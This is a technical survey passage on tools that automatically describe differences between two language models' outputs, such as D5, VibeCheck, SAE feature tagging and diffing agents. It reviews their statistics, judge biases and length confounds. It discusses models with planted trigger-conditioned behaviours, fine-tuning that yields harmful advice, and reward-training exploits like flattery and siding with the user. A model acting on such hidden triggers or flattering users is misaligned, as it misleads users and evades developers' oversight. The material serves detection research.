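On its full collection of 675 real problems, some of which compare two language models' outputs, D5 produced 3,296 findings. Checking them by hand was expensive, so the team picked 21, partly for their good chance of passing, and 13 held up after a correction for testing many at once. Because of that selection, the pass rate is weak evidence about the other 3,275. The automatic judge ranked the 13 in roughly the same order as the crowdworkers did, with a correlation of 0.71, but it scored every one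 higher, with an average validity of 0.29 against the crowdworkers' 0.12. Some of this gap is due to luck, which the validation half is meant to remove, and the rest is due to differences between the judge and the crowdworkers.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues warn that the findings are correlations. One of the 13 was that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. This doesn't necessarily mean that family matters more to women, because they might mention all kinds of people more often. Crowdworkers who associate women with family might also have seen mentions of family where there were none. D5's results also overlap. For example, they list "rude and unprofessional" staff and "rude and unhelpful" staff as separate complaints about an airline.

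### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Neither system matched individual texts in one set with texts in the other. Two policies can answer the same prompts, so their outputs can be paired by prompt. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is built around such pairs. It describes each difference as an axis with a low and a high end, such as tone, running from formal to friendly.

In a typical round, GPT-4o, the proposer, reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five prompts at a time, and suggests axes on which the answers differ. Further prompting merges duplicates and cuts the list to about ten. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then judge every pair of answers on every axis. A judge gives 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its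 choice changes with the order, the system records a 0. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores, with halves rounded away from zero.

An axis has to pass two tests. The judges must agree with each other more than chance would produce, which Dunlap and colleagues measure by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of pairs on which the judges agree and p_e is the share expected from how often each judge gives each score. VibeCheck drops an axis with κ below 0.2. It also drops an axis if the average score across all pairs, called its *separability*, is within 0.05 of zero. A simple classifier then tries to tell from the remaining scores which model wrote which answer. VibeCheck sends the pairs that the classifier gets wrong back to the proposer, with a request for differences not already on the list, and the cycle repeats.

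The separability threshold is lenient enough that, with the main experiment's 839 pairs and judges that seldom return a tie, an axis that doesn't distinguish the models would pass by chance about 15% of the time. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticize VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation. Their own version adds a blinded judge, held-out prompts and a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) have a model list the differences in each pair separately before grouping them into hypotheses.

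### Ten pairs, worked through

Suppose reward training has made a model more flattering and wordier, and a developer has one answer from the original model and one from the trained model for each of ten prompts. The figures are invented, and the example combines VibeCheck's axes with D5's split into halves.

| Prompt | Half | Base words | Trained words | Base praises the user | Trained praises the user |
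|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Peru | propose | 10 | 30 | no | no |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | propose | 80 | 115 | no | yes |
| Comment on my poem | propose | 120 | 170 | yes | yes |
| Explain inflation | propose | 200 | 260 | no | yes |
| Compare two laptops | propose | 300 | 380 | no | no |
| Boil an egg | check | 60 | 90 | no | no |
| Cancel a gym contract | check | 150 | 140 | no | yes |
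| Plan a birthday party | check | 220 | 290 | no | no |
| Assess my business idea | check | 250 | 330 | no | yes |
| Draft a cover letter | check | 350 | 450 | no | yes |

The proposer takes the five pairs in the "propose" half and outputs four axes. Two of them, length and praise, are real changes. The third is offering further help, which the trained policy did at the end of two answers, on Peru and on the laptops. The fourth is that the trained answers are more "insightful", which sounds meaningful but is hard to define precisely.

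Two judges now score the other five pairs, where 1 means the trained answer is higher. On length, both give 1 to every pair except the gym contract, where the answers are only ten words apart. The first judge picks whichever answer comes first, so its score is 0. The second judge picks the base answer both times, so its score is −1. The average is −½, which rounds to −1. The separability of length is therefore (1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

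Both judges score praise as 1 for the gym contract, the business idea and the cover letter, and 0 for the other two pairs. The offer of further help appears in one of the trained model's answers and one of the base model's, so the scores cancel. On insight, the judges agree on only two of the five pairs, or 40%. Given how often each judge uses each score, they would agree on 36% by chance, so κ = (0.40 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.06.

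| Axis | Agreement (κ) | Separability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.44 | 0.6 | keep |
| Praise for the user | 1.00 | 0.6 | keep |
| Offer of further help | 1.00 | 0 | drop, no difference |
| Insight | 0.06 | 0.2 | drop, judges disagree |

A classifier that gives length and praise equal weight correctly identifies the trained answer in four pairs. In the gym contract pair, length and praise favor different answers, so the result is a tie. That pair goes back to the proposer, which may now identify another difference: the trained policy assured the user that the gym was in the wrong. If it does, siding with the user becomes a new axis, and the judges score it in the next round.

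Five pairs are too few to establish anything. Praise differed in three of them, and the trained policy gave more each time. If training had changed nothing, three differences would all go that way by chance one time in eight.

The ten pairs also show why it helps to match answers by prompt. The trained answer is longer than the base answer to the same prompt in nine of the ten pairs. If each trained answer is instead compared with every base answer, which gives the average result of random pairing, it is longer in only 61 of 100 comparisons, because length also depends on the prompt. An answer about laptops is longer than one about eggs whichever policy wrote it. The D5-style hypothesis "is over 200 words long" separates the two sets even less well, since it is true of five trained answers and four base answers, for a validity of 0.1. Matching matters less for a yes-or-no feature such as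 praise. The difference in rates is 50 percentage points however the answers are paired, and matching only reduces the noise caused by some prompts leading to more praise than others.

### Do judges still need to see both orders?

If a judge tends to pick the first answer in close cases, and the base policy's answer always comes first, two identical policies will seem to differ on every axis. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this but doubles the number of judgments. With two judges, two orders, ten axes and 839 pairs, each round requires 33,560 judgments.

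Newer models may have made this precaution less necessary. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that language-model judges from 2026 hardly change their verdicts when two answers swap places. The swap did change the verdicts of all eight cheaper "typed decision models" they tested, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. But these judges were choosing the better answer, whereas a describer's judge has to decide which answer is higher on a particular axis. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language models compared answers containing advertisements on six separate dimensions, and all eight were sensitive to order. On average, 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap, and the rate was 24% for the most consistent judge.

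Part of the disagreement probably comes from how close the answers are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models compare school texts that teachers had rated for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated far apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. They interpret a flipped verdict as a sign that the texts are too close to call, which supports VibeCheck's rule of scoring it as 0. Two policies from the same training run will often give nearly identical answers, so a describer should keep using both orders, or at least randomize which policy comes first.

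### What VibeCheck found

Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. One answer in each pair came from Llama 3 70B and the other from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. VibeCheck described Llama's answers as having more formatting, more jokes, fewer comments on ethics and more personal pronouns. A word count supported the finding about pronouns, since "I", "we" and "you" were about three times as common in Llama's answers as in the other models' answers.

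A classifier using only the answers' scores on the ten best axes identified which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 69% after a single round of proposals, so returning the confusing pairs to the proposer helped. For comparison, the team asked GPT-4o for ten common ways in which language models differ, without showing it any outputs. With that generic list, the classifier's accuracy was 72%.

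The axes were much worse at predicting which answer people preferred, at 61%, and the generic list did equally well. Reading the outputs therefore helped to identify the models but did not measurably help to explain the votes. Dunlap and colleagues caution that even an axis that predicts votes may not be what voters care about, since an accurate answer can also come across as more engaging. They report higher accuracy at predicting preferences in other tests, including 73% on mathematics problems, but in those tests language models supplied the preferences and favoured GPT-4o in 76% of cases, so always choosing GPT-4o would have done about as well.

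To test whether VibeCheck finds the same differences people do, Dunlap and colleagues compared its list with the results of an older study. In that study, 200 annotators each read between 100 and 200 questions with answers from people and from GPT-3.5. The annotators' reports can be summarized as ten findings, and Dunlap and colleagues matched eight of them to VibeCheck's list. Both lists include the findings that GPT-3.5 was more formal, expressed less emotion and gave longer answers, while people cited more sources and told more personal stories.

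Some of the matches are loose. The annotators found that GPT-3.5 refused questions outside its knowledge, and the closest item on VibeCheck's list is that GPT-3.5 added disclaimers to its advice. Three of VibeCheck's ten items (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) match a single finding by the annotators.

VibeCheck missed the findings that GPT-3.5 stuck strictly to the question while people wandered onto related subjects, and that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. It may have partly caught the first, because the full list in the paper's appendix includes an axis running from strict focus on the topic to irrelevant context. Nothing on the list corresponds to the invented facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the misses came from the proposer, GPT-4o, which may overlook weaknesses that GPT models share.

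## Do feature-based tools or investigating agents do better?

The describers in the last section all rely on a language model to find differences in a fixed collection of outputs. Two newer designs each replace part of this method. Feature-based tools use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to tag every output with thousands of features, then find differences by counting the tags. Investigating agents still use a language model to find differences, but it writes its own prompts and reads the answers before choosing the next ones.

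Neither feature-based tools nor investigating agents have clearly outperformed a good plain describer at comparing two models. Feature tagging costs less and picks up small details of wording and syntax, but plain describers write sentences that are easier to act on. Agents can find behaviour that ordinary prompts seldom bring out, but their developers tested them against agents that see only one model, not against the other tools.

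### Tagging outputs with a reader model

As a language model processes text, it computes a list of activations x for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An SAE converts this list into a longer list of feature values a, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b so that the rebuilt list x̂ is close to x while few features are active at once. As a result, many features respond to one recognizable kind of text, such as mentions of dogs. A language model then labels each feature after reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

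Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a describer. Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations. The comparison has five steps:

1. The reader model processes every output, and the tool keeps each feature's highest value across the tokens. A feature counts as present if that value is above zero.
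2. For each feature, the tool subtracts its frequency in one set of outputs from its frequency in the other.
3. The tool keeps up to 200 features with the largest gaps, ignoring gaps below 3 percentage points, and a language model relabels them using examples from these outputs.
4. A language model merges the new labels into at most ten hypotheses.
5. A judge checks each hypothesis against every output.

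The reader is not the model under study. It only reads text that another model wrote, so the method works on the outputs of commercial models whose activations are private. For the same reason, a tag shows what the reader picks up in the text and not what the other model computed while writing it. (Running an SAE on the studied policy's own activations is a separate method, with separate evidence.)

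Tagging could catch flattery that a word count would miss because it has no fixed wording, since one feature might be active on every version of it. This only works if the SAE has such a feature. About 4,000 of its 65,536 features had no description available, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, tagging may be especially likely to miss harmful exploits.

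The counting rule in the first step also tags long outputs more often, because one active token is enough for a tag. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of tokens in both policies' outputs, independently of earlier tokens. It will tag about 33% of 200-token outputs and 55% of 400-token outputs. If one policy's outputs are 400 tokens long and the other's are 200, the feature will show a 22-point gap even though both policies use it at the same rate per token. Reward training often lengthens outputs, so some of the largest gaps may be side effects of length.

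### Known differences, real models and cost

Jiang and colleagues first tested the tool on texts whose differences they knew. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, and the tool compared each rewritten set with the originals. In the other, the tool compared descriptions of films from one genre with descriptions of other films. GPT-5 scored the top five feature labels against the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. As a baseline, they asked GPT-5 to read both sets and write one sentence on the main difference.

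| Method | Tones | Film genres |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 reading both sets | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A single prompt to a strong model therefore did about as well on tones and better on genres. The scoring may even have favoured the SAE, since GPT-5 was instructed to use the closest match when a description had several items, and the SAE provided five labels while the baseline provided one sentence. Some SAE labels described the change only indirectly. For example, a feature that rose when answers became more "organized" had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which scored 0.5.

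On real outputs, the SAE's advantage depended on how many models were compared. Jiang and colleagues looked for what set each of three models apart from nine others. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model its language component was fine-tuned from. In another comparison, they examined Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to coding problems with and without a notice that it was under evaluation or in deployment. For each comparison, they also ran two plain describers, which listed the differences prompt by prompt and then summarized or clustered the lists.

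On average, the SAE's hypotheses showed a larger difference in frequency than those from either plain describer. The team also measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis was true of the target's output and not of the others. The SAE's coverage was better in the comparisons with many models, but about the same or slightly worse in those with only two sets of outputs, which is the situation when comparing a base policy with its trained version.

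In the comparison of LLaVA-Next with Vicuna, the SAE hypotheses concerned sarcasm, which was 5.1 percentage points more common in LLaVA-Next's answers, and stray uses of words like "everybody" and "nobody". For example, one refusal of a sexual request ended with "nobody likes a dirty talker". The summarizing describer instead reported flawed reasoning, which was 5.3 points more common, and factual errors.

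The paper reports that using the SAE reduces token use by a factor of two to eight. The table shows how many millions of tokens each method used to generate hypotheses.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarizing describer | Clustering describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| With and without the notice | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

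The larger saving in tokens comes from reusing tags. Once the reader has tagged a model's outputs, the tags can be used in every later comparison, while a plain describer has to read the outputs again each time. With two sets of outputs, the saving is only about half the tokens. The saving in money may be different, because the reader and the language model in the other pipelines may not cost the same per token.

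Reuse would matter more to a developer who wants to follow a policy through dozens of checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues similarly compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, by searching for features that became more frequent over the generations. Among other trends, they found that models from GPT-4.1 onward offered follow-up help tailored to the user's question. These models were successive releases, but the same search would work on checkpoints from one reward-training run.

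Tags can also link a feature of the prompt with a feature of the answer, which would help with exploits that appear only in some situations. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune the open model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that math prompts were associated with a feature for "hope", because the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to say this, mainly on problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes on coding questions. The team's plain describer had not found the link.

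### How often a hypothesis applies, and how often it is right

Kempf and colleagues compared the two designs more directly. They gave their own version of each design the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each pair of answers to the held-out prompts, a judge rated the hypothesized behaviour as stronger in model A, stronger in model B or neither. They hid from the judge which model the hypothesis named and randomized the order of the answers.

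Let J be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis named, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. With n pairs, the two main measures are

frequency f = (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1) / n

accuracy acc = (number of pairs where J is 1) / (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1)

Earlier work, including Jiang's, used a single number for the difference between two frequencies. In the terms used here, the equivalent is the share of pairs that support the hypothesis minus the share that contradict it:

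f · acc − f · (1 − acc) = f · (2 · acc − 1)

This net frequency can be the same for two very different hypotheses. Here are two invented ones, tested on 500 pairs:

| | Rare and reliable | Universal and barely informative |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the hypothesis applies | 20 | 500 |
| Pairs that support it | 20 | 260 |
| Pairs that contradict it | 0 | 240 |
| Frequency | 0.04 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.52 |
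| Net frequency | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A hypothesis that correctly predicts 20 out of 20 cases and one that correctly predicts 260 out of 500 would rank equally by net frequency, because each is right 20 more times than it is wrong. If the two models were the same, 20 out of 20 would happen about once in a million tries, and at least 260 out of 500 about one time in five. The first hypothesis could describe a rare and serious exploit, while the second may not describe any real difference.

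Kempf and colleagues added two ratings from 1 to 5, each averaged over three language models. *Interestingness* is how valuable a difference would be to a researcher or developer if it were real. *Abstraction* is low for differences in single words or punctuation marks and high for broad patterns of behaviour. A higher abstraction score is not always better, because a hypothesis like "produces better responses" is highly abstract but of little use. Kempf and colleagues also report the acceptance rate, which is the share of hypotheses that the judge upholds on the data used to generate them.

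The interestingness ratings call for some caution. The hypothesis that a model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored 2.67. The hypothesis that the same model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions scored 4.33, although most safety teams would surely rather have the first.

### Three pairs of models

Two of the three comparisons were of a fine-tuned model with its original. Qwen 2.5 7B was fine-tuned on examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave in other areas too, and Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. None of the three tested a policy overoptimized against a reward model.

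The table gives some of the hypotheses in shortened form. The last column applies the formula for net frequency to the reported figures.

| Models | Describer | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Plain | Fine-tuned model gives harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Qwen | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 16% |
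| Qwen | Plain | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73% |
| Gemini | Plain | Preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more vertical bars and hyphens to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 8% |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% | 11% |
| Gemma | Plain | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% | 79% |
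| Gemma | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives shorter answers that soon end | 96.3% | 32.7% | 30% |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The plain describer's hypothesis about it applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs but was right every time. A list sorted by net frequency would put this hypothesis near the bottom, far below the observation that the answers had become shorter. Net frequency also barely distinguishes the two Gemini hypotheses on tables and mathematics, although one is far more reliable than the other.

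Only the plain describer reported that Qwen's answers became shorter after fine-tuning, falling from an average of 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The SAE probably missed this because its features describe what is in the text around a token, and no particular token makes an answer short. It did detect Gemma's shorter answers, apparently through a feature that responds to the end-of-text marker, so this kind of tool can detect changes in length, but not reliably.

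For Gemini, Kempf and colleagues checked the main findings by counting directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Google had not documented either change. The SAE identified the mathematical change explicitly, while the plain describer's output reflected it only indirectly, by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting. The plain describer was better at summarizing the stable version's style, which it described as narrative-driven.

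The two methods had similar overall accuracy and frequency. On the two fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. On the Gemini versions, the SAE averaged 72.3% and the plain describer 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The plain describer's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. The judge also usually accepted more of the plain describer's hypotheses.

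The team also tried a method that needs each model's token probabilities. It runs both models over the same answer and scores each position by

KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. High scores mark places where both models are fairly confident and disagree. At those places, each model writes 20 short continuations, and a language model describes how they differ. On the Gemini versions this turned up single against double dollar signs around equations, and bold text against headings. Like the SAE, it was good at locating small differences and poor at describing larger ones.

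### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Jiang and colleagues concluded that SAEs find bigger differences than language models do and cost less. Kempf and colleagues concluded that a language model alone does about as well, though the two groups' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions.

Jiang's SAE had its clearest advantage when comparing one model against nine. It had no advantage in coverage when comparing two models, which is the only kind of comparison Kempf made. Jiang scored hypotheses mainly by the average difference in frequency, which favours common behaviours over rare ones. Jiang's judge also assessed each answer separately, which probably lowered the plain describers' scores, because their hypotheses often involve a comparison ("more concise", "less helpful") that is hard to assess from one answer. Kempf's judge saw both answers together, on prompts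 that weren't used to generate the hypotheses.

Kempf and colleagues also built a stronger plain describer. Jiang's clustering version always made ten clusters and labelled each from five examples, while Kempf's chose the number of clusters based on the data and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. They also changed the SAE pipeline to generate 40 hypotheses instead of ten and to give the reader model the prompt along with the answer. The prompt matters because an answer like "Yes, you should do it" could be about helping a friend or hurting one.

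Kempf and colleagues did not measure cost, so their results don't contradict Jiang's saving. Someone comparing one base policy with one trained policy has little reason to start with an SAE, but someone comparing fifty checkpoints has much more reason to. The two methods also miss different things, and Kempf and colleagues suggest combining them, using an SAE to detect features and a language model to describe the broader pattern.

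### Agents that write their own prompts

All these tools depend on the prompts they are given. If a trained policy has a strange behavior that only appears in stories about brave firefighters, a thousand ordinary prompts may not produce any examples of it. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried to address this problem with what it calls *diffing agents*.

An agent starts with one of 50 simple prompts, such as a request for a haiku or a question about boiling an egg. In each of at most ten turns, it sends prompts to both models, reads up to five answers from each and decides what to try next. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until the evidence says otherwise, to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails, and to report no difference if no hypothesis holds up. A successful run ends with one hypothesis about what differs and when.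 The agent never sees the models' hidden reasoning.

The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, and another language model picked out the most interesting findings. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's name and sex. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. The team confirmed every difference it spot-checked.

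Because the agent invented the prompts, these comparisons of successive releases give little idea of how often users would encounter the differences. To find out, someone would have to measure how often the hypothesized differences appear in responses to a sample of real prompts.

The team then ran three tests in which they knew the right answer or could control the difference. In the first, the two models were identical, so every reported difference was false. Google DeepMind calls the rate of false reports low and expects it would fall substantially if one agent proposed hypotheses and another validated them.

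In the second test, one of two otherwise identical models received a hidden instruction to behave oddly, but only when the prompt met a certain condition, called the *trigger*. The behaviours were answering in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British English. The seven triggers ranged from the prompt being in English, which was true of all 50 starting prompts, to the prompt containing spelling errors, which was true of none. The agent could earn half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger. A description that was right but too narrow earned a quarter point instead of a half.

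| Trigger | Behaviour | What the agent reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 30 words | French | French answers to English prompts under about 175 characters | 1 |
| Quotation marks in the prompt | No letter "e" | No letter "e" when the prompt has quotation marks | 1 |
| Prompt in English | British English | British English when generating text, even when told to copy exactly | 0.75 |
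| Spelling errors in the prompt | British English | Only one model says it is Gemini when asked | 0 |

The agent often solved the problem fully or partly, and it was much better at identifying behaviours than triggers. The team warns that this gap may just reflect the behaviours and triggers they chose. If the gap holds more generally, an agent might correctly report that a model flatters users more but miss that it does so only when users share their own writing.

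A describer with fixed prompts can also do well on planted behaviours if they show up widely enough. Pope and colleagues instructed one of two identical models to adopt a persona, using 36 personas with four runs each. They tested each persona only on the prompts written for the other 35. Their describer produced at least one matching hypothesis in all 144 runs, and on average 65% of the 35 groups of prompts led to a match. A persona affects answers on most subjects, so the describer doesn't need to search for it. Agents should have more of an advantage with narrow triggers, but neither team tried both kinds of tool on the same triggers.

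In the third test, Google DeepMind checked whether an agent needs to see both models. An agent that sees only one would often notice something as odd as answers in French, so this test used subtler changes: making answers about 10% longer, reversing the model's usual choice between plain text and LaTeX for mathematics, and switching its Python indentation between two spaces and four. The agent that saw both models scored higher on almost every combination of behaviour and trigger.

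In one example, the planted change was in indentation and appeared only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models reported that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, but it missed the connection to animals. The agent with only one model reported that the model always named cats and dogs in its stories Barnaby, which may well have been true but wasn't the planted change. Two-space indentation is a normal style, so it only looks like a change when compared with the original model's four spaces.

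### The assumption that no tool found

All three designs failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues asked the model questions such as what to wear to a wedding and confirmed that it has this habit, but neither of their describers mentioned it. Both reported shorter, less detailed answers and some repetitive or broken text, and the plain describer also reported that the model made up facts.

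To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They then drew 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user. The difference between the models was not significant, and the original model's overall rate was slightly higher. A larger test with 513 of the most suitable prompts gave the same result.

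The judges were also unreliable. For example, two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but a judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Even with a better judge, the describers could hardly have reported a difference that barely appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that target the behaviour, or using a method with access to the model's internals.

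An agent can choose its own prompts, so Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about weddings, but it didn't find the assumption either. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short single paragraphs with little formatting, left out code blocks, and no longer identified itself as an AI when giving safety advice. The differences the team checked seemed to be real.

The team thinks the problem lies in the model organism rather than the agent, because fine-tuning a model to have one strange behaviour usually causes other changes, some more conspicuous than the intended one. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post attributes these changes to the training examples, which were short plain paragraphs answering questions related to gender. The commenter suggests instead telling the original model that the user is female, collecting its answers to a more representative range of questions, and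 fine-tuning it on those answers without the instruction. The fine-tuned model should then keep the original's style and differ mainly in assuming that the user is female.

This explains the failure, but the agent's design is still partly at fault. An overoptimized policy is also likely to have changed in several ways at once, with longer answers and heavier formatting hiding a subtler, worse change. Each of the agent's runs ends with a single hypothesis, so 50 runs can all report only obvious changes. VibeCheck partly avoids this by asking for differences that are not already on its list, and an agent could do the same if each run started with the findings of earlier runs.

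## Which shifts do the tools find: length, formatting, hedging, flattery?

When one change in a policy's outputs hides another, the more visible change is usually length. A script can measure length, nearly every describer reports it, and a judge will often rate a longer answer as more thorough and careful. Formatting causes similar problems. Hedging and flattery are harder to find. Counting hedging words is of little use without knowing which answers were right, and flattery mostly appears when users have shared an opinion or their own work.

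Much of the recent evidence comes from tests of reward models alone, which can suggest what training will change but cannot confirm it.

### Length can move in either direction

Older reward models mostly favoured long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

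All five models showed a significant length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest model chose the correct answer at chance when it was short and far more often when it was padded. Several newer models favored short answers, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A describer that reports shorter answers after training may therefore have found an exploit too.

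In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compare models before and after training. They had a reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained two instruction-tuned models on those pairs. With the reward model FsfairX, the average answer grew from 1,968 to 2,368 characters for Llama 3 8B and from 1,507 to 1,931 for Gemma 2 9B. The trained models were not overoptimized by the usual measure, since their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo also rose.

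A second reward model, GRM, makes the result harder to interpret. On a standard benchmark, FsfairX chose the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. GRM scored about 89% to 90% in both cases, so it showed almost no length bias. Yet training with GRM lengthened Llama's answers by 11% and Gemma's by 18%. Some of that growth may have been useful content, or the benchmark may have missed a bias that affected training, and character counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

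### When "more thorough" only means longer

VibeCheck in effect listed longer answers three times, once as "more thorough". Duplicates like these take up space on a short list that other findings could fill. Describing length as thoroughness also makes a policy sound improved when it has only become wordier, so it helps to check whether a hypothesis still holds for answers of equal length.

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, scoring 1 if the trained policy's answer shows more of a quality, −1 if the base policy's does and 0 for a tie. The average scores below are invented.

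| Length of the trained answer | Pairs | "More thorough" | "Praises the user more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the base answer | 200 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 10% to 50% longer | 500 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| More than 50% longer | 300 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Over all pairs, thoroughness appears to change far more than praise. *Matching* means keeping only the pairs in the top row, where the two answers have nearly the same length. In those pairs, the difference in thoroughness disappears but the difference in praise remains. Matching discards four-fifths of the data, and the remaining prompts may be unusual. For example, if they are mostly short factual questions, nobody would expect either answer to be thorough.

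*Regression* uses every pair. For pair i, with a trained answer of length L₁ and a base answer of length L₀, fit

sᵢ = a + b · log(L₁/L₀) + error

where s is the judge's score. When the lengths are equal the logarithm is zero, so a is the score to expect at equal length. If typical length ratios in the three rows are 1, 1.3 and 1.8, a comes to about 0.04 for thoroughness and 0.22 for praise, in line with the matched pairs. But if training lengthened almost every answer, there would be few pairs near zero, and a would depend on the assumption that the line continues straight into a region with no data.

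The regression should compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen otherwise, although their example corrects reward scores and not a describer's hypotheses. They retested a published method that fits a curve of score against length over answers to many different prompts and then subtracts the curve. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and in three of the models the correlation changed sign. Choosing the best of several answers to a prompt depends on the same-prompt correlation.

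Shinoda and colleagues found a similar overcorrection when they applied a regression of this kind to FsfairX. The regression largely replaced a bias toward polished answers with a bias against them. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs of answers where style and quality conflicted, but fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where they agreed.

A third option is *rewriting*. A language model shortens the trained policy's answer to the length of the base policy's, and the judge compares the two again. This tests the claim directly, but the rewriter has its own tendencies and may cut an opening compliment first because nothing else depends on it. Sending the base answer through the same rewriter, with an instruction to keep its length, at least ensures that the same model has rewritten both answers. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. It uses lengthened and shortened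 answers to learn how a reward model represents length, and includes a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share, to separate the rewriter's style from length.

Any of these controls can also remove a real difference. If a trained policy adds a necessary safety warning, the warning makes its answers longer, and a base answer of the same length must contain something else. Reporting both the raw and controlled scores is safer.

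Agreement with the user is particularly hard to separate from length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight existing chatbots to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had decided that all of these people had. Answers that took the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after allowing for the chatbot and the post. This is probably because an answer that agrees has no criticism to explain. If so, agreement causes the shorter length, and holding length constant would distort the difference under study.

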